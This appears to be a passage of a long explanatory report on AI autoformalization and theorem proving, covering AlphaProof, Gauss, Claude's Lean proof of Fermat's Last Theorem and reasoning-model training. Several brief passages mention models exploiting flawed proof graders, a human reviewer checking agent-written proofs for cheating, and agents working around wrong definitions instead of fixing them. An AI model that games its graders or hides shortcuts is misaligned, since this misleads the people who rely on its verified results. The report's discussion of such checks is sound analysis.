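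Pretraining is probably the main reason that direct translation worked, despite Szegedy's doubts in 2019. Isabelle's largest library made up at most 0.18 per cent of Codex's training data, and the web contained almost no English problems paired with Isabelle versions. Codex must therefore have drawn on its training in English and programming languages, or learned the task from the few examples in the prompt. Model size also mattered. On a word problem about schoolgirls lining up in rows, PaLM failed with 8 billion and 64 billion parameters but succeeded with 540 billion.

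The choice of problems also helped. Competition problems are short and self-contained, so they have none of the distant assumptions that had worried Szegedy. Isabelle's libraries also already defined most of the concepts. Codex did worse on more advanced mathematics. It used the wrong kind of product when translating "An arbitrary product of compact spaces is compact", because it did not distinguish between products of numbers, sets and topological spaces.

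### Two rounds of expert iteration

Wu and colleagues then used the translations to train the prover Thor, a 700-million-parameter language model that could call on Isabelle's automatic tools. Codex translated 3,908 problems, and Isabelle accepted 3,363 of the results as well-formed statements.

The training method was expert iteration. Let M₀ be the original prover, B the human proofs in Isabelle's libraries, and Sᵢ the set of proofs that the prover finds in round i. After each round, the researchers went back to M₀ and trained it on

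B ∪ S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ

to get the next prover, Mᵢ. They measured each version on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems that people had formalized by hand, half of which served as the final test.

| Prover | Translated problems it proved | Score on the miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|
| M₀, before training on translations | 782 of 3,363 | 29.9% |
| M₁, after one round | 1,011 of 3,363 | 34.0% |
| M₂, after two rounds | Not reported | 35.2% |

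Thor improved from 29.9 to 35.2 per cent, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 29.6 to 35.2 per cent, but the first figure was an earlier system's record.

This is still the clearest evidence that translated problems help. All three versions had the same size and starting point, so a better base model can't explain the difference. Each retraining included another pass over the human proofs, which may account for a little of the gain. The gain was also small in absolute terms. Thor went from solving about 73 of the 244 test problems to about 86, and the second round added only three. Two rounds are too few to show whether the improvement was about to stop.

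Codex stayed the same throughout, so nothing the prover learned improved the translations. Wu and colleagues thought a translator could improve by making its own training pairs from formal mathematics, because Codex was much better at turning Isabelle into English than the reverse. It translated 29 of 38 advanced statements into English more or less correctly, though they judged these by a more relaxed standard. They hoped that improved versions of their method would produce the feedback loop that Szegedy had described and reach human level at both translating and proving.

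### How AlphaProof trained

AlphaProof applied the same idea with far more computation and used Lean instead of Isabelle. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a fine-tuned version of the language model Gemini translated about a million problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the output at about 80 million formal statements, roughly 80 for each problem.

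A separate network did the proving. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, AlphaProof treats a proof as a game in which the position consists of the current goal and the facts proved so far, and the moves are Lean tactics. The network had learned from 300 billion tokens (pieces of text), and then from 300,000 examples of single proof steps in Mathlib. After that it practised on the translated statements:

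1. A scheduler picks a statement and decides whether to try to prove it or to disprove it. It chooses disproof half the time.
2. The network proposes tactics, and a tree search of the kind used in AlphaZero explores where they lead.
3. Lean checks each step, so the search can only end in a valid proof.
4. The network trains on the steps of successful proofs, with a tenth of the examples still coming from Mathlib.

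The search differs from AlphaZero's because a tactic such as induction splits a goal into several, and the prover has to prove them all, whereas a chess player needs only one good move in each position.

Much of the skill lay in choosing what to practise. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaProof in *Nature*, give the weights that the scheduler used:

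| Status of the statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| "Interesting" | 1 |
| Undecided | 0.1 |
| Fully proved | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

"Interesting" here probably means that the prover sometimes proves the statement and sometimes fails, whether or not a mathematician would care about it. The scheduler was a thousand times more likely to pick such a statement than one the prover had mastered. It also allowed a longer search after each failure, starting at 250 simulated steps and multiplying the limit by 1.17 each time, up to a maximum of 16,000, which it would reach after 27 failures.

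Some of the resulting proofs are remarkably short. A problem from the 2020 olympiad gives four real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1.

The variables in the exponents make this hard to handle directly. AlphaProof's first step was to apply the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, using the four numbers both as the values and as their weights. This gives

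aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d²,

so it is enough to prove an ordinary polynomial inequality. The second step gave that inequality to one of Lean's automatic tactics, with a few hints about the differences between the numbers. The whole proof has only these two commands. The main idea was to choose the right known theorem and the right values to put into it, which is premise selection of the kind that DeepHOL had practised in 2019.

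### Training during the test

AlphaProof can also keep learning while it works on a particular problem, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. It generates variations of the problem, such as special cases or related claims, and runs the training loop on these and the original. Learning from the easier variations helps the network prove harder ones and, ideally, the original.

Hubert and colleagues report how often AlphaProof solved past olympiad problems with different amounts of computing. A TPU-day is one day's work by one TPU, a Google chip for machine learning.

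| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, search only | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours, search only | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variations | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variations | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much computing in the last row as in the first. That roughly doubled its score in number theory and combinatorics, and raised its algebra score by less than two-thirds. Going from 50 to 500 TPU-days added only about three to five points in each subject. AlphaProof was still improving, but each further gain took far more computing than the last.

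Combinatorics remained the weakest subject by a wide margin. Translation may be part of the reason. Combinatorics problems often describe games, boards or procedures that are awkward to state formally, so the prover may have had fewer good problems to practice on. The scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

### The 2024 olympiad

Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, chair of the problem selection committee, gave all four solutions full marks. The total of 28 out of 42 was a silver-medal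 score, one point short of gold.

The machines and the contestants worked under different conditions. Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while the machines solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for the others. Experts also translated the problems into formal language by hand, although the project relied on machine translation for training.

Several of the problems ask the contestant to find something, such as all functions with a given property, but a formal prover needs a finished statement. In the Lean community's thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a reader named Oliver Tacmon asked how AlphaProof got the statements to prove, then found the explanation in the paper. The team had used the public model Gemini 1.5 Pro, with access to Python, to generate hundreds of candidate answers, which included every answer needed. AlphaProof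 still had to prove the answers correct, which was the harder task, but an informal language model had supplied part of each solution.

*NanoProof* (2026), a paper about a prover that uses much less computing, lists AlphaProof's reported use as 100,000 TPU-days for translation, 80,000 for reinforcement learning and up to 500 for each test problem. Translation therefore took more than half of the computing for training. In that respect, Szegedy was right that much of the work would be in translation.

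### Why mistranslation did little harm

Wu and colleagues' prover improved even though Codex got only about a quarter of its translations fully right. Szegedy had feared that a translator's mistakes would compound. If the sample of 150 was typical, only about 1,000 of the 3,363 practice statements matched the original problem exactly, and nobody reported how many of the proved statements did.

A wrong translation is usually still a valid exercise. Suppose a textbook says that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is even, and the translator leaves out the word "consecutive". The new statement is false, and the prover can refute it with 1 × 1 = 1. Suppose instead the translator writes that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is never 1. This also differs from the textbook, but it is true, and the prover can try to prove it. In both cases the prover works only from the formal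 statement, and Lean checks the argument against that statement, so the prover learns only correct reasoning.

This works because the prover is the part that learns, and it trains only on checked proofs. Mistranslations can corrupt a translator that trains on them, as in Szegedy's design. AlphaProof also tried to disprove statements, which made use of false ones that would otherwise have wasted its time indefinitely, and the weights removed most statements that had become trivial. *DeepMind's latest* quotes Thomas Hubert, one of the project's leaders, telling Ars Technica that "there are many ways you can capitalize on approximate translations".

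A mistranslation is especially harmful if it adds an assumption that contradicts another one, such as by making n both even and odd. Every conclusion then follows, and the prover learns only to look for contradictions. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists such empty statements among the errors that remain common, along with changes of meaning and lemmas the model made up. Errors that Lean can detect have become less of a problem because translators can now use its error messages to correct their work.

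Accuracy matters much more when the statement is the one people want proved, which is why Google DeepMind translated the olympiad problems by hand. But hand translation is also unreliable. The same 2026 paper cites an audit of the Lean version of miniF2F, in which Azim Ospanov and colleagues found systematic differences between the original problems and their formal versions, although people had written both. Small differences between provers' scores on this test may therefore reflect errors in the test as much as the provers' ability.

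### The open provers

Other groups soon released provers that anyone could use. DeepSeek-Prover, from 2024, also built a large set of formal problems from natural-language ones. Later provers relied more on informal reasoning. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes how Kimina-Prover alternates between natural language and pieces of Lean code in its reasoning, and how DeepSeek-Prover-V2 combines an informal and a formal model. Both of these, and Goedel-Prover-V2 from the same generation, write a whole proof at once, whereas AlphaProof builds it one tactic at a time.

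Developers also began to train these provers on one another's proofs. *Spark-Prover-X1* (2025) collected formal statements, dropped those that were incorrect or too easy, and used DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 to write the first proofs. Its own model then went through several rounds of expert iteration and one round of reinforcement learning. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it makes the result hard to interpret, because a good score could come from the model's own practice or from training on the other two provers' proofs.

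By 2026, tests on harder and newer problems had shown the limits of these models. Qiu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MechMath*, tested Goedel-Prover-V2 on the twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. It solved none in 32 attempts at each problem. The general models Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 also solved none when they had to write the Lean proof alone.

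The same Gemini model then solved 11 of the 12 as part of MechMath, an agent that uses Lean repeatedly. Gemini writes a solution in ordinary language and then turns it into Lean. If part of the proof still fails after several corrections, MechMath replaces the smallest faulty part with a placeholder, treats the gap as a new problem and starts again. In its stronger configuration, it spent an average of $18.50 and just under two hours on each solved problem.

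The underlying model didn't change, so the improvement from 0 to 11 came entirely from how the agent used it, with no further training on translated problems. Lean was essential for the error messages it gave the agent during the work, rather than for rewards during training. A formal checker can therefore be valuable to a system that learned most of its mathematics from informal text.

Research mathematics is harder still. *AIProver* (2026) reports results on 771 items that a system had to formalize and prove, counting a result only if Lean accepted it and it kept the original meaning:

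| System | Accepted by Lean | Also faithful, gaps allowed | Also faithful, fully proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer, a statement translator | 58.9% | 4.9% | 0.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 45.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer followed by Goedel-Prover-V2 | 22.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.4% | 23.1% | 23.0% |
| AIProver | 94.8% | 39.0% | 36.7% |

The test is somewhat unfair to Goedel-Prover-V2, which its developers built to prove statements, not to translate them. But adding a specialist translator helped very little, and Claude Opus 5, a general model, did more than ten times as well as the combination. The gap between the first two columns shows how often a translation passes Lean's checks but is still wrong. Mathematicians could not use these wrong translations, although a prover could practise on many of them without harm.

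### Problems without human text

Szegedy had thought that the interestingness problem would keep a machine from inventing its own exercises. Several groups have since tested this.

AlphaGeometry, the predecessor of the system used at the 2024 olympiad, learned from computer-generated geometry problems. As Ju and Dong (2026) explain in *AI for Mathematics*, a program places random points, and a symbolic engine derives everything that follows from the diagram. The program then adds more points and repeats the process. It traces each conclusion back to the facts it depends on, which yields a problem with a minimal proof. A language model trained on these proofs learned to suggest useful extra points, which is often the inventive step in a geometry proof. The improved AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83 per cent of the olympiad geometry problems of the previous 25 years, and it solved the 2024 problem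 within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version.

In geometry, at least, the random theorems made useful exercises without anyone having to judge whether they were interesting. But Ju and Dong point out that the method depends on an engine that can derive all the consequences of a diagram, and that such systems rarely transfer to other fields without major changes. They also describe HAGeo, a later system that performed about as well by using fixed rules to choose extra points, such as midpoints and intersections. Olympiad geometry may be narrow enough that a machine can do well without good mathematical taste.

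A much stricter experiment allowed no human mathematics in training. In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) built an agent that began with three axioms of propositional logic, which deals with words such as "not" and "implies". It also had one rule of inference, which let it conclude Y from X and "X implies Y". The agent combined these at random, kept every theorem it reached, and used the theorems as goals for further practice. This is close to the hindsight method that Szegedy had proposed.

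The agent also had to choose which theorems to keep as lemmas, and Ota and colleagues gave it a definition of usefulness with two parts:

- **Generality.** The agent discards a theorem if it is a special case of another. It keeps A → A, for example, and drops (A → B) → (A → B).
- **Difficulty.** Among the rest, it prefers theorems that it has proved before but can't reliably prove again. If it has tried a theorem n times and succeeded m times, it estimates its chance of success as (m + 1)/(n + 2) and gives priority to the lowest values.

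Suppose the agent has tried one theorem eight times and proved it once. The estimate is 2/10, or 0.2. If it has proved a second theorem in seven of eight tries, the estimate for that one is 0.8. The first theorem makes the better lemma because it saves more work.

Over six generations, the agent discovered tens of thousands of theorems and chose 38 of them as lemmas. It found proofs for 30 per cent of a set of 30 textbook problems, against about 23 per cent for GPT-5 at its highest setting, which had one attempt at each and had to work in the same unfamiliar system. GPT-5 did better when it received the agent's lemmas. Some of these look familiar, such as the rule that a contradiction implies anything. Others are strange, including

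(¬A → ¬(B → (C → B))) → A.

B → (C → B) is always true, so its negation is always false. The theorem therefore means that if denying A leads to a falsehood, A is true. This is proof by contradiction in a form you wouldn't find in a textbook. It resembles the "alien" mathematics that Szegedy had warned about, though a person can still decode it.

These results show that a machine can use a simple rule to select helpful theorems in propositional logic, but they are much weaker evidence about mathematics in general. Propositional logic has no numbers, shapes or functions, and a program can decide whether any of its statements is true by checking all the cases. The agent's definition also measures only how much a theorem helps the agent prove other theorems, not whether those theorems are worth proving.

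Other attempts have reintroduced human judgement. Ota and colleagues cite a system by Kasriel's group that uses a language model to assess whether a new theorem seems useful. They also cite STP, by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, in which a language model alternates between making conjectures and proving them. Such models were trained on a great deal of human mathematics, so they may have learned what people tend to find interesting. AlphaProof avoids the difficulty differently, by generating variations on olympiad problems that people chose. Szegedy's premise has therefore held up better for choosing research questions than for producing exercises.

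### What limited the loop

A fixed collection of problems eventually stops being useful. AlphaProof's scheduler mostly ignored statements the prover had mastered and dropped those it had disproved, so the supply of useful practice shrank as the prover improved. The remaining problems were either just within reach or too hard to provide any training signal. Generating variations at test time added useful problems, but only ones related to a single target problem, and it took a great deal of computation.

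Szegedy counted on a steadily improving translator to supply new problems, but the published experiments provide little support for that part of the loop. Wu and colleagues never retrained Codex, and in Google DeepMind's diagram of AlphaProof, translation comes before the training cycle. Translators improved a great deal between 2022 and 2026, but the most visible cause was progress in general language models, which developers had many other reasons to improve.

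It is hard to say how much of AlphaProof's ability came from the translated statements. Hubert and colleagues reported results by subject for different amounts of computing per problem. To isolate the effect of the translations, they would have had to vary the number of statements while keeping the network the same. The translations were probably essential, since Mathlib's 300,000 proof steps were few next to 80 million statements. Only the small 2022 experiment measured the effect of translated statements directly.

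The evidence suggests that the loop worked well but ran into rising costs and depended on outside models, rather than accelerating by itself until it surpassed mathematicians. Nobody has shown that a larger or better-designed loop would fail. By 2026, Aarhus University, where a developer of the successor system AlphaProof Nexus works, described the strongest systems as agents built on general language models, whether they wrote their proofs in Lean or in ordinary language. Google DeepMind had already entered a version of Gemini that worked without Lean in the 2025 olympiad.

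## When did machines learn to formalize whole papers and books?

Machines began to formalize whole papers and books in 2026, about seven years after Szegedy's draft. Math, Inc. (2026), the company Szegedy had joined, reported that in February its agent Gauss formalized a research paper given only the paper itself. In August Claude, Anthropic's language model, formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In November a start-up called Axiom claimed to have formalized the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry. Szegedy had expected superhuman problem solving to follow "very soon" after this stage.

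Companies chose most of these projects and reported most of the figures. The projects don't show that a machine could formalize any paper on request, the ability Szegedy had in mind. In the AIProver test, the best system faithfully completed only 37 per cent of the items.

| Date | Material | System | Lines of Lean | Time taken | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Strong prime number theorem | Gauss | About 25,000 | About three weeks | Wrote a detailed plan, split hard steps, checked key statements |
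| February 2026 | Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions | Gauss | About 200,000 | Two weeks for 24 dimensions | Began the 8-dimensional proof |
| 2026 | A logic textbook | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3 | 85,000 | Six person-months of expert work | Rewrote about 30 per cent of the main definitions and theorems |
| August 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude | 13 million | 11 days | Wrote the final statement, set some priorities |
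| November 2026 | Stacks Project, about 7,654 pages | Axiom's agents | About 16 million | Not stated | Set a loose structure, taught the agents good style |

### The prime number theorem and the blueprint

The prime number theorem estimates how many primes there are up to a number x. The simplest estimate is x/ln x, and a more accurate one is the integral li(x). There are 78,498 primes up to one million, and the two estimates give about 72,382 and 78,628. In the strong form of the theorem, the error in li(x) is at most a constant times x · e^(−c√(ln x)), for some positive number c.

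A long formalization usually starts from a blueprint, a document that breaks the proof into definitions and lemmas and records which depend on which. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, compares the mathematician to a program manager who designs a project while people around the world "fill the holes". Gauss, an agent like MechMath, took over the work of filling those holes.

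The work went roughly like this, as Poiroux (2025), in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, explained to Lean users:

1. People write the statements in the blueprint, with an informal proof of each lemma. A language model wrote some of these proofs.
2. Gauss translates a statement into Lean and tries to prove it, starting mainly with lemmas that depend on no others.
3. If it fails, it reports a likely reason. The translation may be wrong, the step may be too big, or the informal statement may be false.
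4. A person corrects the statement or adds smaller lemmas in between, and Gauss tries again.

One lemma about an antiderivative needed a whole network of smaller lemmas. Adam Topaz, a Lean user, remarked that a written proof would leave most of the blueprint's lemmas unstated. This kind of expansion is normal. Patrick Shafto, who manages a research programme on AI and mathematics at the US defence agency DARPA, gives an example in his slides, *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*. One theorem took 39 definitions and lemmas to formalize, although the whole paper contained only 19.

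People wrote the blueprint and checked the critical Lean statements by hand, so Math, Inc. understates their contribution when it describes it on its project page as "targeted human scaffolding". Gauss generated four of the seven main files. The team adapted the other three from an existing human project led by Kontorovich and Terence Tao, and used Gauss to repair the proofs. According to Rute in the same discussion, Math, Inc. contrasted Gauss's three weeks with the 18 months the human project had spent on an earlier form of the theorem. Rute pointed out that the project's members had been learning Lean as they went.

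Rute also asked what would happen if Gauss needed the fact that 1/2 < 1 but stated it for natural numbers. Lean rounds division of natural numbers down, so 1/2 becomes 0 and the lemma becomes 0 < 1, which is easy to prove but useless to a later step that needs one half. Poiroux replied that mistranslations had caused this kind of trouble a few times. Gauss sometimes skipped the bad lemma later and sometimes used it, and people had to step in when it led to something unprovable.

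### Sphere packing from the paper alone

The sphere packing problem extends the question behind the Kepler conjecture to any number of dimensions. Sidharth Hariharan and his colleagues were already formalizing the 8-dimensional case by hand when Math, Inc. contacted them. In autumn 2025 the company told them it had formalized smaller parts of their project. "Then the communication stopped," Hariharan told Scientific American. Poiroux, who works at Math, Inc., said the company's team was too small to both help with the project and improve its system, so it worked on the system.

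According to Math, Inc., the human team had estimated that the 8-dimensional case would take six more months with existing tools. Gauss helped finish it and then formalized the 24-dimensional case in two weeks. Its only input was the original paper, and it searched the literature for anything else it needed. The code grew from 70,000 lines to about 200,000.

This is the earliest case here of an agent formalizing a whole research paper without a human blueprint. The paper was probably easier for Gauss than an unrelated one would have been, because the two proofs use similar methods and code for the 8-dimensional case already existed.

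### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof relies on large areas of number theory and geometry. In September 2025 Rute doubted that Gauss's approach would scale to it. He had counted about 30 definitions in the prime number theorem code, all basic, while Fermat's Last Theorem needs many difficult ones. Buzzard, who had led a community project to formalize a proof of the theorem since 2024, said he would be "elated" if Math, Inc. finished before him. Claude completed a formal proof of the theorem eleven months later.

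Claude's early attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng of Anthropic had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind it, describes its main idea as a single structure of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents can use this structure to find their next task without remembering the whole project. Prove2Me also keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation, and gives each statement a description in ordinary language so that other agents can find and reuse it.

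Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how dozens of agents worked in parallel from 7 to 17 August 2026. They usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, an agent found that the proof of a lemma, which another agent had rated as a few days' work, depended on a theorem by Kenneth Ribet that was listed in the plan as months of work. Other estimates were too pessimistic. On the fifth morning, the plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Barry Mazur's part of the argument, but the agents finished it that evening.

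People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities, but they wrote no other Lean and no mathematics. The agents still depended heavily on earlier human work. They followed a published version of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two human projects. The result contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas.

Buzzard compiled the code himself and checked it for cheating, as The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports. He had an agent find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned. He thought it extremely unlikely that the agents had used a trick to finish. In his view, the proof added nothing to mathematics, but it showed that people would soon be able to formalize new research as it appeared. In *FLT*, on his blog Xena,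 he noted that the proof also completed a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalize, which had stood for 20 years.

Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a tiny bogus proof of the same theorem. The bug has since been fixed. Anthropic had also run two external checkers on Claude's proof.

The run used about six billion output tokens. The Next Web calculates that these would cost $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model. That excludes the cost of what the agents read, but a company pays less than the public price to run its own model. By comparison, Buzzard's project has a grant of £1 million over five years.

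### Textbooks and the Stacks Project

Formalizing a textbook can fill gaps in Mathlib that hold up work on research papers. Slides from Groupe Calcul (2026), a French scientific computing network, present AutoformBot, a Meta system that formalizes textbooks. Machine Heart's *How Meta’s AI Consumed 183 Billion Tokens* reports that AutoformBot turned 26 undergraduate and graduate textbooks into more than 630,000 lines of Lean.

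The Stacks Project is far more ambitious than a textbook. Johan de Jong of Columbia University started it in 2005, and it covers material from university algebra to advanced algebraic geometry. Its contributors are still adding material, correcting mistakes and making definitions consistent, according to Columbia News. In *Formalizing Chapters of Stacks Project*, Jiang (2024) suggested that 10 to 20 students at Peking University formalize parts of it by hand, perhaps beginning with the chapter on fields.

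Axiom announced on 4 November 2026 that its agents had translated the whole work, at an average of about 2,000 lines of Lean per page. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, the company set up a partial hierarchy and let the agents find tasks they could do in parallel. Ashvin Swaminathan, who works at Axiom, called algebraic geometry a "huge black hole" in formal mathematics that the new code fills. Mehta relies on Axiom's account and mentions no outside review. Until independent experts examine the code, it is much weaker evidence than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Buzzard compiled and inspected.

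### Faithful definitions

A review of the Stacks code would also be harder than Buzzard's review. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, and a program confirmed that Claude's version matches the one in Mathlib. If an agent had defined some advanced concept incorrectly along the way but the proof was still valid, the theorem would still be true. The Stacks Project has no single final statement, and mathematicians use it for its definitions and its thousands of separate results, so a reviewer would have to compare each definition and result with the original.

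In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) show how often definitions can go wrong. They used general-purpose language models to formalize a logic textbook. An agent first mapped the book's concepts and chose a kind of Lean object for each. It then wrote the data types, functions and theorem statements, in that order, leaving placeholders for the proofs. The system searched for counterexamples to the statements before filling in the proofs.

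Experts on the team still had to deal with more than 600 problems. The agents missed assumptions that the book had introduced many pages earlier, as Szegedy had feared in 2019. They also wrote statements so loose that the proofs were trivial. When an early definition was wrong, later agents tended to work around it instead of correcting it, which spread the problem.

One such error concerned a rule for proving that something is true of every x. The rule requires a proof for an arbitrary y, but the agent left out the condition that y must be arbitrary, which comes at the very end of a long definition. Without that condition, someone who has assumed that y is even can conclude that every number is even. Lean accepted the definition because even an incorrect rule of logic can be validly defined. The mistake was discovered only when an agent kept failing to prove a later theorem and couldn't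 tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. This fits Szegedy's view that wrong definitions are exposed when they are used, but a person had to find the cause.

Feng and colleagues say they proved 86 per cent of the book's theorems and lemmas, but elsewhere in the paper they count complete proofs for 81 of 145 (56 per cent). They also tested 17 models on formalizing parts of the book. The best scored 20.3 per cent under a strict comparison with the version the experts had approved.

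A formal proof can also differ from the text it accompanies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that mathematicians found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, although they thought the Lean code probably contained a solution.

### Reusing and reviewing the code

Lean users found the prime number theorem code valid but poorly organized. Filippo Nuccio searched it for `structure` and `class`, the Lean keywords that group related objects and assumptions under one name, and found neither. He would have expected a human team to create such abstractions in a project of that size. David Renshaw found duplicate lemmas and others that followed trivially from Mathlib. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa attributed the poor organization to the instructions, because in his experience language models write better-organized code when told to.

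Formal code also needs upkeep, because new versions of Lean and Mathlib often break old proofs. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, considered the ability to repair broken proofs essential for any agent contributing to shared libraries. She had already considered upgrading one of Gauss's files and found that it produced an error.

More than 750 people have contributed to Mathlib, according to de Moura in *Lean*. Claude's proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib and takes nearly twenty times as long to compile. Anthropic acknowledges that the proof is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. The Next Web reports that Mathlib does not accept reviews by AI, and that its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-generated code because most of what they receive is poor. Mathlib already had about 3,000 proposed changes open.

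Some developers do without human review. Lean Pool, a library listed in Lean's package index, Reservoir, relies instead on automatic style checks and the judgement of language models. It holds 129 projects and 900,009 lines. It can grow much faster than Mathlib, but it is also more likely to accept an unfaithful definition.

A less drastic solution is for people to review only the definitions and the main statements. De Moura estimates that Mathlib needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover modern research mathematics. If he is right, people could check all of those definitions and leave the proofs to machines.

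Some early evidence suggests that companies can build on their own code. In late November, Inc. Russia reported that Axiom had used its formal library to find a new proof of a theorem from 1974. In a separate project, the company assumed three published theorems as axioms instead of formalizing their proofs, so Lean's guarantee depends on those theorems being true and correctly translated. Neither result had gone through a full independent review.

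### General models or specialised provers?

General language models did most of the formalization in the cases where the model is known. Anthropic describes the one that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem as a general-purpose research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Feng and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3. Math, Inc. did not tell Lean users which models Gauss used, and Rute suspected it might be an agent built around existing models with little or no extra training.

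Specialised provers were still used. In one project listed on Reservoir, a person fixes the definitions and checks the final statement, while agents write the Lean code and send difficult lemmas to Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic. Axiom is the main exception to the use of general models, because it trained its own models for mathematics. Its chief executive, Carina Hong, says most other verification start-ups have not done this. If outside experts confirm the Stacks formalization, it will be strong evidence that specialised training works at this scale, but not that it works better than a general model.

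Szegedy had expected a translator to reach this level by training on its own successful translations. The published accounts of the logic textbook and Fermat's Last Theorem describe no such training. The agents made progress by adding theorems that other agents could use.

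## What produced the research results of 2025 and 2026?

General language models produced the best-known AI results in research mathematics, and they seem to have found most of them by reasoning in ordinary mathematical language. Lean usually came afterwards, as a check on an existing argument. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released in November 2026 is harder to classify, because he published it only as Lean code and public descriptions of the work leave unclear how far Lean guided the search.

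### How reasoning models learn

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model, which has learned to predict the text in books, papers, websites and code. Its developers then use reinforcement learning to make it better at working through problems at length before it answers. The easiest problems to train on are those with a known answer.

Suppose the question is how many positive whole numbers divide 360. Since 360 = 2³ · 3² · 5, a divisor can contain from zero to three 2s, from zero to two 3s, and either one 5 or none. That gives 4 · 3 · 2 = 24 divisors. Training on this question goes roughly like this:

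1. The model writes several solutions, say eight, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program compares the final answer of each solution with 24. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0.
3. The program subtracts the average reward of the group. If three of the eight solutions are right, the average is 3/8, so each right solution scores 1 − 3/8 = 0.625 and each wrong one scores −0.375.
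4. The program adjusts the model to make the text of the right solutions more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method of this kind, which also scales the scores, and used it to train its R1 model in 2025. If all eight solutions are right, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The most useful problems are therefore those the model solves only some of the time, as was also true for AlphaProof.

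The program checks only the final answer, so a solution that divides 360 by 15 for no good reason still arrives at 24 and earns the full reward. But a method that gets one question right by luck usually fails on the next. Over many thousands of varied questions, sound methods earn more, and the reward on average pushes the model toward them. Szegedy's argument had assumed that such a loose check would teach a machine to reason badly.

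Most problems in research mathematics require proofs, which have no final answer to compare. Developers can use a second model to grade each proof as an olympiad marker would, with a reference solution or a list of the steps that earn points. These graders make mistakes, which the model writing the proofs may learn to exploit. Developers can reduce this risk by training the grader on proofs that experts have marked, or by using several graders and accepting only proofs that all of them pass. A proof assistant would be stricter, but it can check only mathematics written in its formal language.

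Neither kind of reward requires formal mathematics. A competition problem with its answer, or a textbook exercise with a model solution, can be used without first translating it or building a library of definitions. The model can also draw on what it learned in training about fields that Lean's libraries barely cover. The shortage of formal theorems that Szegedy had described in 2019 therefore no longer limited how much mathematics a machine could practise.

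Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, says AI advanced in pure mathematics before other serious disciplines because mathematics is easy to check. He adds that mathematicians paid by OpenAI and Anthropic taught the models how an expert thinks through a problem. Tony Feng had told Harris the opposite about his own work, and outsiders can't check either account.

Outsiders also can't check how much formal mathematics goes into the training, because the laboratories don't publish how many Lean proofs they train their models on, or how often a reward depends on Lean checking a proof. General models now write Lean very well, so their training probably included a lot of it, but this practice may not have made them better at finding ideas.

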